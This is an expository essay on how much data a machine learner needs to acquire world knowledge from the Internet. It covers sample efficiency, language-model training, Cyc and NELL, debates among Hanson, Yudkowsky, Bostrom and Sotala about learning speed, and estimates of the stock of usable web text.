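# Whether a general-purpose machine can learn about the world from the Internet, and how much data it needs

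## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that learns by predicting text. It is built around a neural network, a set of simple, connected calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on much of the writing that people have put on the Internet. The trained program can answer questions about medicine, Roman history or tax law, although nobody programmed those subjects into it. Such programs are the first real test of an old hope in artificial intelligence research, that a single learning procedure would acquire most of what people know if it were given enough text.

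The question is whether a learning program given the Internet would come to know what an educated adult knows, and if so, how soon and from how much data. The program starts with no hand-written knowledge, such as a dictionary, a table of capitals, or a rule that water runs downhill.

"Know" here refers to world knowledge, meaning facts and regularities about things, people, places and events, as distinct from grammar. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of a sentence that names the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Grammar is enough to predict that the sentence ends with a name, but predicting that the name is Virginia Woolf requires world knowledge.

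The question is about a general-purpose learner, meaning a single learning procedure that can acquire knowledge in many fields without being redesigned for each. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which any two learning or search procedures perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. No learner, then, can be good at every conceivable problem. Even people, who easily find their way through two-dimensional mazes, can do almost nothing with four-dimensional ones. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks. For a machine that learns from the Internet, the natural range is whatever people know and write about.

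Discussions of whether a machine can learn about the world from the Internet often mix three questions: whether broad knowledge can come from reading at all, how long the reading takes, and how many examples it requires. One learner can be faster than another and still need more examples. Suppose a birdwatcher and a program each have to learn to tell two similar warblers apart in nine out of ten photographs. The birdwatcher studies 30 labelled photographs for a minute each and finishes in half an hour. The program needs 300,000 photographs but processes 1,000 a second, so it finishes in five minutes. The program is six times as fast but needs 10,000 times as many examples.

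Whether a program's greater need for data matters depends on how much data exists. If there are only 5,000 labelled photographs of the two birds, the program runs out after five seconds and falls short of the mark, while the birdwatcher is unaffected. A faster computer would shorten the five minutes but wouldn't add any photographs. The same is true of text. Needing more data may only mean using more electricity when people have written millions of pages on a subject, but it may determine whether the program learns the subject at all when they have written only a dozen.

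### Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance, given what it knew at the start. Let P be the learner's prior, which is everything it knows or assumes before it sees the data, and let θ be the score it has to reach on some test. Then n(θ, P) is the smallest number of examples after which a learner that started from P scores at least θ. A learner with a lower n is more sample-efficient.

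Which of two learners is more data-efficient can depend on the threshold θ. Learner A might reach 60 per cent after 100 examples and never improve, while learner B takes 1,000 examples to reach 60 per cent and 20,000 to reach 95. A is then ten times as efficient at a threshold of 60 per cent, but it never reaches 95. Someone has to choose the threshold at which a task counts as solved, so Chollet describes it as subjective. Plotting score against data also requires a convention, because extra data occasionally makes a model worse. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore records, for each amount of data, the best score reached with that amount or less.

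The figure means even less without P. A Spanish speaker may be reading Portuguese newspapers within weeks, while a person who speaks only Japanese may need a year or more, but that difference doesn't show that the Spanish speaker is the better learner. Chollet makes the same point about tests of machines. A developer who knows the task in advance can get a high score by building in unlimited prior knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, and the score then reveals little about the machine's ability to learn. Testers can't make the comparison fair by removing the prior entirely, because a program has to assume something about data to learn from it, if only that new cases will resemble old ones.

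A person's prior is hard to state. Chollet follows Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology which holds that infants are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and the geometry of space. Some go further and treat all of evolution as training data that a person never has to see. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), replies that the genome is far too small to hold the parameters of a trained model, and that evolution more plausibly found good settings for the learning process. The disagreement matters because Chollet counts inborn learning strategies as part of the learner being measured, not as a head start. So if Patel is right, evolution gave people a better learning procedure, and the comparison with machines is fairer than it first looks.

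The test also has to contain something new. A table that stores every training example will score perfectly on those examples and be useless elsewhere. Chollet defines the distance between training and test, which he calls generalization difficulty, with a formula:

GD = H(S | T) / H(S)

Here T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S. H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has T to work from. GD is zero if T already passes the test and close to one if T is no help. There is no general way to compute H exactly, so the formula is more useful for defining GD than for measuring it, but it explains why two learners with the same n may differ greatly in what they have achieved.

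Measuring how much data a machine needs also requires deciding what counts as one example. For a program that learns a video game by trial and error, researchers count steps of play. For a language model, they usually count words or pieces of words. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) instead uses a program to count how often each fact in a list occurs in the training text, then relates that count to whether the model gets the fact right. These measures can differ greatly for the same model, which might read a trillion words and meet a particular fact in only five sentences. The cost of training depends on the trillion words, but the five sentences are a better guide to how fast the model learns that fact.

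Computational efficiency is distinct from data efficiency. It concerns the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and more computation can often make up for less data. Suppose a program makes four complete passes, or epochs, through a corpus (the body of text it trains on) of a million words. It uses a million words of data and about four times the computation of a single pass. If it performs as well as another program that made one pass through three million words, it has used two million fewer words but more computation. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs, describe how far computation can substitute for data in this way. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train models on small corpora, likewise distinguishes training on limited data from work that saves compute, time or money.

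Higher scores are easily mistaken for better sample efficiency. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, points out that the standard tests for game-playing programs let researchers generate enormous numbers of samples in simulation with little effort. Scores can then rise from year to year even if programs need as many samples as before. That may be harmless in a simulator, but it is a problem on a real robot, where each sample takes time and adds wear to the machine.

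### How a model learns from one sentence

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Only the unusual word is broken up. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token, so a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words. The ratio varies with the model and the language.

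Training then consists of predicting the next token from the tokens so far, an enormous number of times. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". The network takes the tokens up to "for" and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In their simplified example, with a vocabulary of four, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

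The text itself contains the answer, "all", so nobody has to label anything. The error at this position is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true next token. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and here it is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. If the true token had been "that", the loss would have been −log₂ 0.08, or 3.64 bits. A probability of 1 for the true token would have given a loss of 0. The probabilities given to other tokens affect the loss only by leaving less for the true one.

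The same thing happens at every position in the phrase. In the table below, the last probability comes from Jurafsky and Martin, and the others are invented.

| Tokens so far | True next token | Probability | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | long | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| So long | and | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| So long and | thanks | 0.05 | 4.32 |
| So long and thanks | for | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| So long and thanks for | all | 0.44 | 1.18 |

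The average is 3.04 bits per token, about the same as guessing evenly among eight tokens each time. At each position the network receives the true text so far, regardless of what it predicted at the previous step.

Training improves the network by adjusting numbers called parameters, which start at random values. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for all parameters at once, how much a slight increase in each would raise or lower the average loss. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. One step might raise the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.46, reducing its loss from 1.18 bits to 1.12. The process then repeats with the next batch of text.

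*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, gives the usual reason for expecting a model to learn about the world by predicting text. Its rough figures are in bits per character, so they are lower than the per-token figures in the table. A model that guesses blindly needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, learning to spell to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together to under 3. At around 2 bits, the model begins to produce sentences like "Jefferson was President after Washington", and to get the order right reliably it must have learned something about American history. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits. As the easy regularities run out, further gains have to come from facts, logic and common sense, because those are what still separate a good prediction from a bad one.

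Average loss is therefore a poor choice of θ for anyone interested in knowledge. Most of the fall in loss comes early, as the model learns spelling and grammar, and Gwern estimates that having no grasp of "he" and "she" would add less than 0.02 bits per character to a model's loss. The argument shows that a perfect predictor would have to know a great deal, but it doesn't establish how much text an actual network needs to come close. Though Gwern had by then come to accept the idea, he admits that the argument alone had never convinced him, partly because the training might have required more text than exists.

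### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large corpus. Fine-tuning further adjusts the pretrained model's parameters on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal documents or instructions paired with good responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Jurafsky and Martin describe its use to make models more helpful and less harmful, with people's preferences as the score. Developers also use it on problems with checkable answers. Patel notes that the model must already have some chance of finding a right answer to such a problem, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

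In in-context learning, the user puts a few worked examples or a page of documentation into the model's input, and the model's predictions change to reflect that material. The model's parameters stay the same, so the improvement disappears when the user removes the material.

Each of these has its own n and its own P, so two people can look at the same model and disagree widely about how fast it learns. One sees it pick up an invented notation from a single example in its input and calls it quick, measuring from a prior that already contains the pretraining. The other measures from the random numbers the model started with, counts the trillions of tokens it read first, and calls it very slow. The choice of unit can widen the disagreement. Patel observes that reinforcement learning may have a model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one problem, so counting problems gives a much smaller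 total than counting attempts for the same training run.

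## The early case for a machine that learns by reading

Alan Turing made an early case for a machine that would learn most of what it knows. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he estimated how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass as a person in conversation, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers would need fifty years, provided they never threw anything away. Turing proposed instead to program the mind of a child, which he pictured as a notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages, and then to educate it.

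He also saw that the method of teaching would limit how fast the machine could learn. A teacher who can only reward or punish conveys roughly one yes or no at a time, so Turing wanted the machine to take instruction in a symbolic language as well. He assumed, as a first approximation, that educating it would take about as much work as educating a child. Large language models support his idea of starting with blank pages, since they start from random numbers and get their knowledge from text. But he greatly underestimated the amount of teaching required, as these models have needed at least thousands of times more words than a person hears or reads.

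### Knowledge entered by hand

In 1984 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat began building Cyc, a very large database of everyday knowledge. People would enter facts by hand until the system had enough knowledge to ask questions, read and learn by itself. Turing had thought much of this work would be too slow to do by hand. Lenat's earlier program Eurisko had searched for useful rules of thumb and for better ways of searching. He concluded from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they have so little knowledge, and that his colleagues paid too much attention to architecture, the design of the program itself.

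Suppose a story mentions that Maria left the ice cream in the car on a hot afternoon and was cross when she came back. The writer doesn't explain that ice cream melts, because every reader knows it. A program that lacks this fact can't connect Maria's mood with the car, so it learns almost nothing from the sentence. Writers therefore leave out the knowledge that a beginner most needs, and somebody has to supply it in another way. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck for AI. They thought researchers could make only limited progress by adjusting "empty AIR", their acronym for architecture, implementation and representation.

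Cyc's staff enter each fact as a logical statement. "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a works-as link between two entities, Bob and engineer. An inference engine then chains such statements into proofs. For example, if engineers have studied mathematics and Bob works as an engineer, the engine can prove that Bob has studied mathematics. Cycorp, the company behind the project, says the database contains 25 million axioms and 40,000 predicates, which are the types of link. Cycorp still has customers, and one attraction is that they can inspect every step of the reasoning behind a conclusion.

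However, reading never replaced hand entry as Cyc's main source of facts. Cyc may have been too small, so its history doesn't refute Lenat's theory. But language models learned to read without any hand-entered facts, so a large stock of them isn't necessary for learning from text. This doesn't contradict Lenat's weaker claim that a learner who knows more learns faster, which may well be true.

A group at Carnegie Mellon University led by Tom Mitchell tried to build a system that needed far less information typed in by hand. Their Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, began running in January 2010 with nearly two hundred categories and relations, such as "city" or "plays for team", and ten to fifteen examples of most of them. It searched some 500 million web pages for phrases that appeared around those examples, such as "mayor of" before "Boston". It used these phrases to find new examples,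 then repeated the process with the new examples. To limit mistakes, the group combined several extraction methods and added rules, for instance that nothing can be both a city and a person.

After 67 days NELL had about 242,000 beliefs, and its developers estimated that 74 per cent of them were true. Accuracy fell during the run, from about 90 per cent for beliefs added in the first third to 57 per cent for those added in the last third, because the program used its wrong beliefs as examples and drew more wrong beliefs from them. For instance, NELL classed "Internet cookies" as baked goods and then, since people delete both cookies and files, classed computer files as baked goods.

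Lenat's theory predicts this kind of mistake, because a reader who knew what computers and biscuits were wouldn't make it. By 2015 NELL had over 80 million candidate beliefs, though it had high confidence in only a few million. Most were separate statements that one thing belonged to a category or was related to another thing in a certain way. The project showed that a program could collect facts from the Web for years with little help, but it didn't produce one that could read an ordinary page and explain it.

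### Architecture or content

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. The answer depended largely on Lenat's question of whether intelligence comes from a large amount of accumulated knowledge or from a few insights about architecture. Progress should be gradual and spread over many projects if intelligence depends on accumulated knowledge, but one project might quickly pull far ahead of the others if it depends on a few insights.

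Hanson thought Lenat's view reasonable. He admired Cyc's size and integration and expected any serious AI project to import its knowledge, even if the project had to translate it into a new form. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained hardly any knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, would play as well as before. Cyc might still count and check simple logic, but "cat" would now be something like G1757, and nothing in the system would connect that symbol with cats. Yudkowsky added that a trainer can get a chimpanzee, whose mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up the signs "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in order, but nobody can tell the chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

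One participant had a good answer to the renaming test. A lone statement that G1757 stands in relation G1758 to G1759 could mean that the cat is on the mat or that the dog is under the sofa. But G1757 appears in many statements in a large system, and one that describes the shape of its pupils would rule out a dog. Cryptographers use the term "unicity distance" for the length at which a coded message has only one plausible reading, and a big enough web of statements might have something similar. The argument fits language models better than it fit Cyc, because a model receives its tokens as bare numbers, with none marked as the name of an animal, and has to learn how they relate from an enormous number of sentences.

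Another participant argued that information is knowledge only for someone equipped to use it. Hundreds of books can help a keen beginner become a strong amateur at the board game Go. Programmers had all of those books, but he said no program had reached that standard. He thought it was easy to obtain the information but hard to process it, which is what an architecture does.

Hanson replied that Cyc is more structured than ordinary prose and easier to parse, so he predicted that machines able to use it would be feasible well before machines able to use human writing. When someone doubted this, another participant asked him whether he really imagined an AI that skipped curated databases and went straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open Web.

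That is roughly what happened, so Hanson had the order wrong. No leading language model depended on Cyc for its knowledge, probably because parsing wasn't the main difficulty. Ordinary writing repeats the same fact in thousands of different settings, and a model that learns by prediction can check itself against every next word. Cyc has few such repetitions, and it is small. Even at ten words an axiom, it would come to 250 million words, about a thousandth of the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc had a lot of content but still didn't learn fast, and that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong kind.

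Hanson did better on the larger question. Yudkowsky expected that a machine with the right architecture could do without much of the knowledge people had accumulated. He saw support for this in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at Go without studying human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs and determine exactly who won each one. Nothing comparable exists for Roman history or tax law, and the systems with the broadest abilities have all learned from vast amounts of human writing.

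Yudkowsky also underestimated how much hardware a mind would need. He guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a human's. Hanson wrote in 2011 that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That describes the following decade well. In 2012, the image-recognition network AlexNet beat its rivals largely because its makers trained it on graphics processors, which let them make it much bigger.

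Still, later events didn't entirely support Hanson. Wikipedia and many scanned books already existed in 2008, but no program could do much with them. That changed partly because of faster computers and partly because of better ways of training networks, including a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Programs could then learn law, chemistry and French from the same text through a single training procedure. Yudkowsky later claimed this as a point for his side. He had argued in 2008 that a system with humanlike ability in one demanding field would be able to learn many others, but it is much less clear that he expected the design to be so simple. The successful approach combined people's accumulated writing, which Hanson rightly valued, with a general learner that took it in without anyone coding the knowledge by hand.

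### How little evidence an ideal reasoner needs

Yudkowsky had another reason to think a machine could learn from little data. In *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008, he imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and people record the changes as bits. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, and then the changes stop for ten years.

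The researchers in the story find that the message isn't compressed. It falls into groups of 32 bits and nearly repeats itself after 512 groups, so they lay it out as a grid of 256 rows. After years of argument, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a step in a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes by fixed local rules. To guard against theories that only fit the data in hindsight, the researchers show bright students the first 32 rows and test how well their models predict the remaining 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to show that the objects have moved slightly, as the five-dimensional theory allows, and that no leading automaton theory fits. The third grid shows how the motion changes, and by the fifth, the data look almost exactly as everyone expected.

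Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his evidence. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading theory.

If a billion hypotheses are equally likely, and each predicts a definite yes or no for any observation, the most useful observation is one on which they divide evenly, because half of them fail whatever the result. After k such observations, 10⁹/2ᵏ hypotheses remain. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, thirty observations can single out one hypothesis in a billion, and forty can single out one in a trillion.

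Halving is the best that an observer can expect on average, and most observations achieve much less. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of p predict "yes". The observer sees "yes" with probability p and rules out 1 − p, or sees "no" with probability 1 − p and rules out p. The expected share that goes is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50 per cent when p is 0.5, but only about 2 per cent when p is 0.99. An observation with p at 0.99 carries about 0.08 bits on average, so an observer would need roughly 370 of them to gain 30 bits.

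Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses a procedure called Solomonoff induction. It gives every computer program that might have produced the observations a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. It then discards the programs that the data contradict. One defender of the story guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write down. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so that many bits of well-chosen evidence could make up for the theory's low starting weight. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has over 7 million bits, which looks like more than enough by this count.

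The weak point is the assumption that the bits are well-chosen. In a 2023 reply, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argued that hardly any of them help to choose between theories of gravity. Two frames might show that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, and a third might suggest that it is accelerating. Further frames quickly become less informative, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20.

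A steady downward acceleration also has many possible causes. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so a reasoner who prefers simple theories would find it less plausible than the alternatives.

The webcam also could not detect two apples attracting each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move roughly a billionth of a metre. (The figure in titotal's post is even smaller because of a division error, but the conclusion holds.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between masses in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish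 built an apparatus with heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's required evidence that was even harder to obtain, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. titotal then revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory.

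Readers who defended Yudkowsky made some fair points. He had claimed only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, but titotal had read him as claiming that the frames would make it fairly likely. One reader added that Newton's theory may seem simpler only because people learn it first. Einstein's equations might be just as short to a mind used to curved geometry, even if they take more work to calculate with. The same reader declined to defend the claim about three frames and thought it might be an overstatement. titotal conceded that general relativity was a natural step for Einstein, who already knew about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but pointed out that a reasoner with three frames of an apple doesn't know about either.

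A program that reproduces the video also has to describe a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them, and that description may be much longer than the laws of physics. A reasoner that penalises length might therefore prefer clumsier laws that make the picture easier to describe. Nobody in the discussion could say how long the description would be, so the kilobyte estimate does little to settle how much data the reasoner would need.

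I think titotal is right about the apple. The bound on what a bit can do is correct, but it doesn't establish whether a given video contains the relevant bits.

The other objection is that the ideal reasoner needs infinite computing power, as *That Alien Message* openly assumes. No real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Even a search limited to programs 300 bits long would have to try 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yudkowsky doubts that any mind will come close to the limit. He claims only that the limit lies far above what people achieve. The civilisation in his story does well with finite resources, but it applies all of its mathematics to the problem and thinks for ten years between grids. In the terms of the previous section, it has a very rich prior P and uses a lot of computation to keep n small.

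World knowledge raises a separate problem, because most of it can't be worked out from a short formula, as the fall of an apple can. A person's birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, and knowing a million other birthdays gives almost no help in predicting it. The same is true of most names, dates and places, so any learner, however clever, has to be told them. Telling can be very quick, though. Picking a country's capital out of a thousand towns takes about ten bits, and one trustworthy sentence supplies all ten. An ideal reader would need to see the fact only once, which is a standard for judging how many mentions real models need.

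### Reading the Internet all at once

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave reading a part in a larger argument about sudden progress. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how long a machine of roughly human ability would take to become vastly more capable than people. He distinguishes a slow transition of decades or centuries from a moderate one of months or years and a fast one of minutes to days. He models the speed as

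rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimization power or halving recalcitrance doubles the rate of improvement.

Recalcitrance might be low partly because of what Bostrom calls a content overhang, a store of useful knowledge that people have already written down but the machine hasn't yet absorbed. Suppose engineers build a system that understands text as well as a person does but reads a thousand times as fast. It could do fifty years of reading in under three weeks. Once its makers connected it to the Internet, it would gain a great deal of knowledge almost at once, with no improvement in its design.

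The best reply appeared in 2014, in an online reading group on the book run by the AI researcher Katja Grace. It is a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, the group's post on this chapter, and is probably Grace's, since she had said she would put some of her own thoughts in the comments. The commenter asked why anyone would have a human-level system that reads at enormous speed but hasn't already read most of the Internet. Learning to read well would itself take a lot of reading, and developers would surely let a weaker system use such an easy source of improvement. The system would therefore already have made the gain by the time it reached human level.

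Another participant replied that weaker systems may be unable to read at all, and that the ability may arrive suddenly with some new algorithm. The same participant admitted that the argument then depends on the algorithm's sudden arrival, which has to be explained without appealing to the overhang. A different defence was that the order of events hardly matters. If a machine already has superhuman speed and has read an enormous amount when its reasoning reaches human quality, it will be more capable than any person from that moment.

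Events fit the reply much better than they fit Bostrom's scenario. Developers trained their programs on web text while those programs were still poor at nearly everything, and it was by reading that the programs approached human ability. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had learned from some eight million web pages and still tended to lose track of a story after a few paragraphs. There was also no point before which machines could learn nothing from text. Gwern's figures suggest that even a weak model can learn something from a page whose argument it can't follow.

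The defence about order is also partly right. Language models had learned facts from far more fields than any one person while their reasoning was still unreliable, so as their reasoning improved, they could apply it to a large store of knowledge.

Part of the overhang may also remain despite the reply, because a model can process a page without learning what is on it. If a model needs to see a fact many times before it can recall it, then the Internet still contains a great deal that the model has processed but not retained. A more sample-efficient learner could quickly learn those facts from the same text. The size of that gain depends on how much present models miss, which nobody could have estimated in 2014.

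### How fast expertise could grow

Expertise takes more than knowing many facts. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), used research on human experts to ask how quickly a machine might become one. In the account he draws on, expertise consists largely of mental representations, which let a person recognise a situation and know what to expect from it. An experienced firefighter sees a typical garage fire and knows what to do without comparing options. In an unfamiliar case, the firefighter mentally simulates what would happen, such as how a rescue harness would press on a trapped person's body.

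People build these representations through practice, which does little without feedback. Sotala cites a comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. A forecaster faces the same kind of task every day and soon finds out whether it rained, while intelligence analysts meet a new kind of problem each time and may never find out whether they were right.

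A language model gets immediate feedback on every token, which is ideal for learning what people write. But that feedback doesn't show whether the writer was correct. A model trained on decades of stock tips could become excellent at predicting the next sentence of a tip and still be unable to predict which shares will rise. It would learn more from text that also records how the shares performed afterwards.

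Some evidence suggests that people can learn a lot about an unfamiliar field by reading and thinking carefully. Sotala discusses the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which volunteers put probabilities on political events. The most accurate volunteers, the "superforecasters", had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which perfect forecasts score 0 and guessing scores 0.5. After the first year the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, and by the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other people's 100 days ahead. One superforecaster, asked whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains, began by reading about how such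 tests work.

Sotala thinks that machines could go further than people, who seem able to mentally simulate only about three causal factors and six steps, while a computer might handle many more. The timing would depend on hardware and better software, and he expects that a machine might do much of the software research itself. He finds no meaningful lower bound on the time required, and concludes that AI systems might become major or even dominant actors within days or weeks.

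Failing to find a minimum time is compatible with a transition of three weeks or of thirty years, and the research on experts gives some reason to expect delays. A machine that forecasts an event 300 days ahead has to wait 300 days to find out whether it was right, however fast it reads. It can avoid the wait by practising on past events, but only where somebody recorded both what people knew beforehand and what happened.

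## What the Internet holds and how long a machine takes to read it

A machine that learns by reading can learn only what people have written where a program can reach it. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of such text in *Will we run out of data?*, and other researchers usually cite their estimate. They worked with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and revised their figures in 2024.

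They took Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and put it at about 250 billion pages. From Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped web pages, they worked out that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about four bytes, so the stock is

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, especially the first, since the index might hold anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages. The team therefore calculated the total many times, using values drawn from each range. The median was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Their method suggests that Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, which is odd because people keep adding pages. They allow for anything between no growth and 10 per cent a year.

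Search engines don't index everything, so the team also estimated an upper limit. They used statistics from large online platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They then scaled this figure by the number of Internet users in other years and added up the years to get about 3,100 trillion tokens.

Much of the indexed text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues think that, after removing duplicates, developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of it without making a model much worse. At the median estimate, that leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens. Developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which the team treats as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 revision, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens,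 with a 90 per cent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure includes repeats, so the amount of distinct text worth training on is probably well below 300 trillion tokens.

### From crawl to corpus

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves each page it finds as a file of code. The file is 10 to 20 times as large as the text a visitor would read. Extraction keeps the text and removes the scripts and layout instructions. This leaves about 1,300 words for the average page.

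*OLMo* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the further steps used to build Dolma, the institute's open corpus. They include filtering by language, quality and content, removing duplicates, and mixing the web pages with other sources such as code. The Common Crawl part of the finished corpus held about 3.7 billion pages and 2.2 trillion tokens.

Much of a crawl consists of duplicates. *Dolma* (2024) describes three rounds of removal. The first dropped repeat visits to the same web address, which made up 53.2 per cent of documents. The second dropped identical pages at different addresses, such as a news story that several papers carried, and removed 14.9 per cent of what was left. These two rounds leave about 400 of every 1,000 documents in the crawl. The third removed 18.7 per cent of paragraphs, mostly standard material such as the note about the author under every article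 in a column. All three rounds look for exact copies, so a fact that ten journalists word differently still appears ten times.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor, Dolma 3, which the institute has also published in full. Early filters cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion, or 15 per cent, before deduplication and selection for quality. The final pool held 9 trillion tokens, including scientific papers that the team converted from PDF files. If the crawled documents were of average length, they contained around 440 trillion tokens, so the pool was roughly 2 per cent the size of the raw crawl. Most of the discarded text was probably no loss to a learner, because so much of a crawl is pages saved more than once.

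Quality is harder to judge than duplication, and Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that it has no standard measure. They call one dataset better than another if training on the same amount of it produces a better model. By that standard, heavy filtering improves a dataset. In one experiment they cite, researchers got the best model by training on a tenth of the original crawl, and adding the rest brought no apparent benefit. Another group showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than hand-picked collections.

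This standard can't detect the loss of facts that the tests don't cover. Suppose the only account of a village's 1953 flood is on a badly written page. A filter that selects for polished prose may well discard the page, and the model's test scores won't change, because no test covers the flood. Filtering can therefore improve average performance while removing some long-tail facts, which appear only a few times in the corpus. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a pair of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a larger multilingual corpus meant to capture more long-tail knowledge from different cultures. DeepSeek also filtered out pages that programs had generated in bulk from templates.

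### How much of the text models have used

The best figures come from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two 2026 models, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion tokens and the larger, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) gives 17 trillion for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI. Its corpus drew on more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, most of it web pages that other models had rephrased. The larger version of Olmo 3, from 2025, used 5.5 trillion tokens in its main stage of pretraining.

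OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the size of the corpora used to train their leading models. Open-weight developers often omit much about their training data too. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* points out that DeepSeek gives its token counts but doesn't name its datasets or the sources it licensed. Only a few projects, such as Olmo, let outsiders check whether a particular fact was in the training text.

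In 2024 the largest known training sets held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI combined that trend with a projection of computing power and concluded that one training run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The 2022 version of the forecast had expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. The date moved after the experiments on filtered web pages raised the estimate of good text about fivefold, and after others showed that models could benefit from repeated text. The forecast needs a wide margin of error, because a change in what researchers count as good text helped move it by four years.

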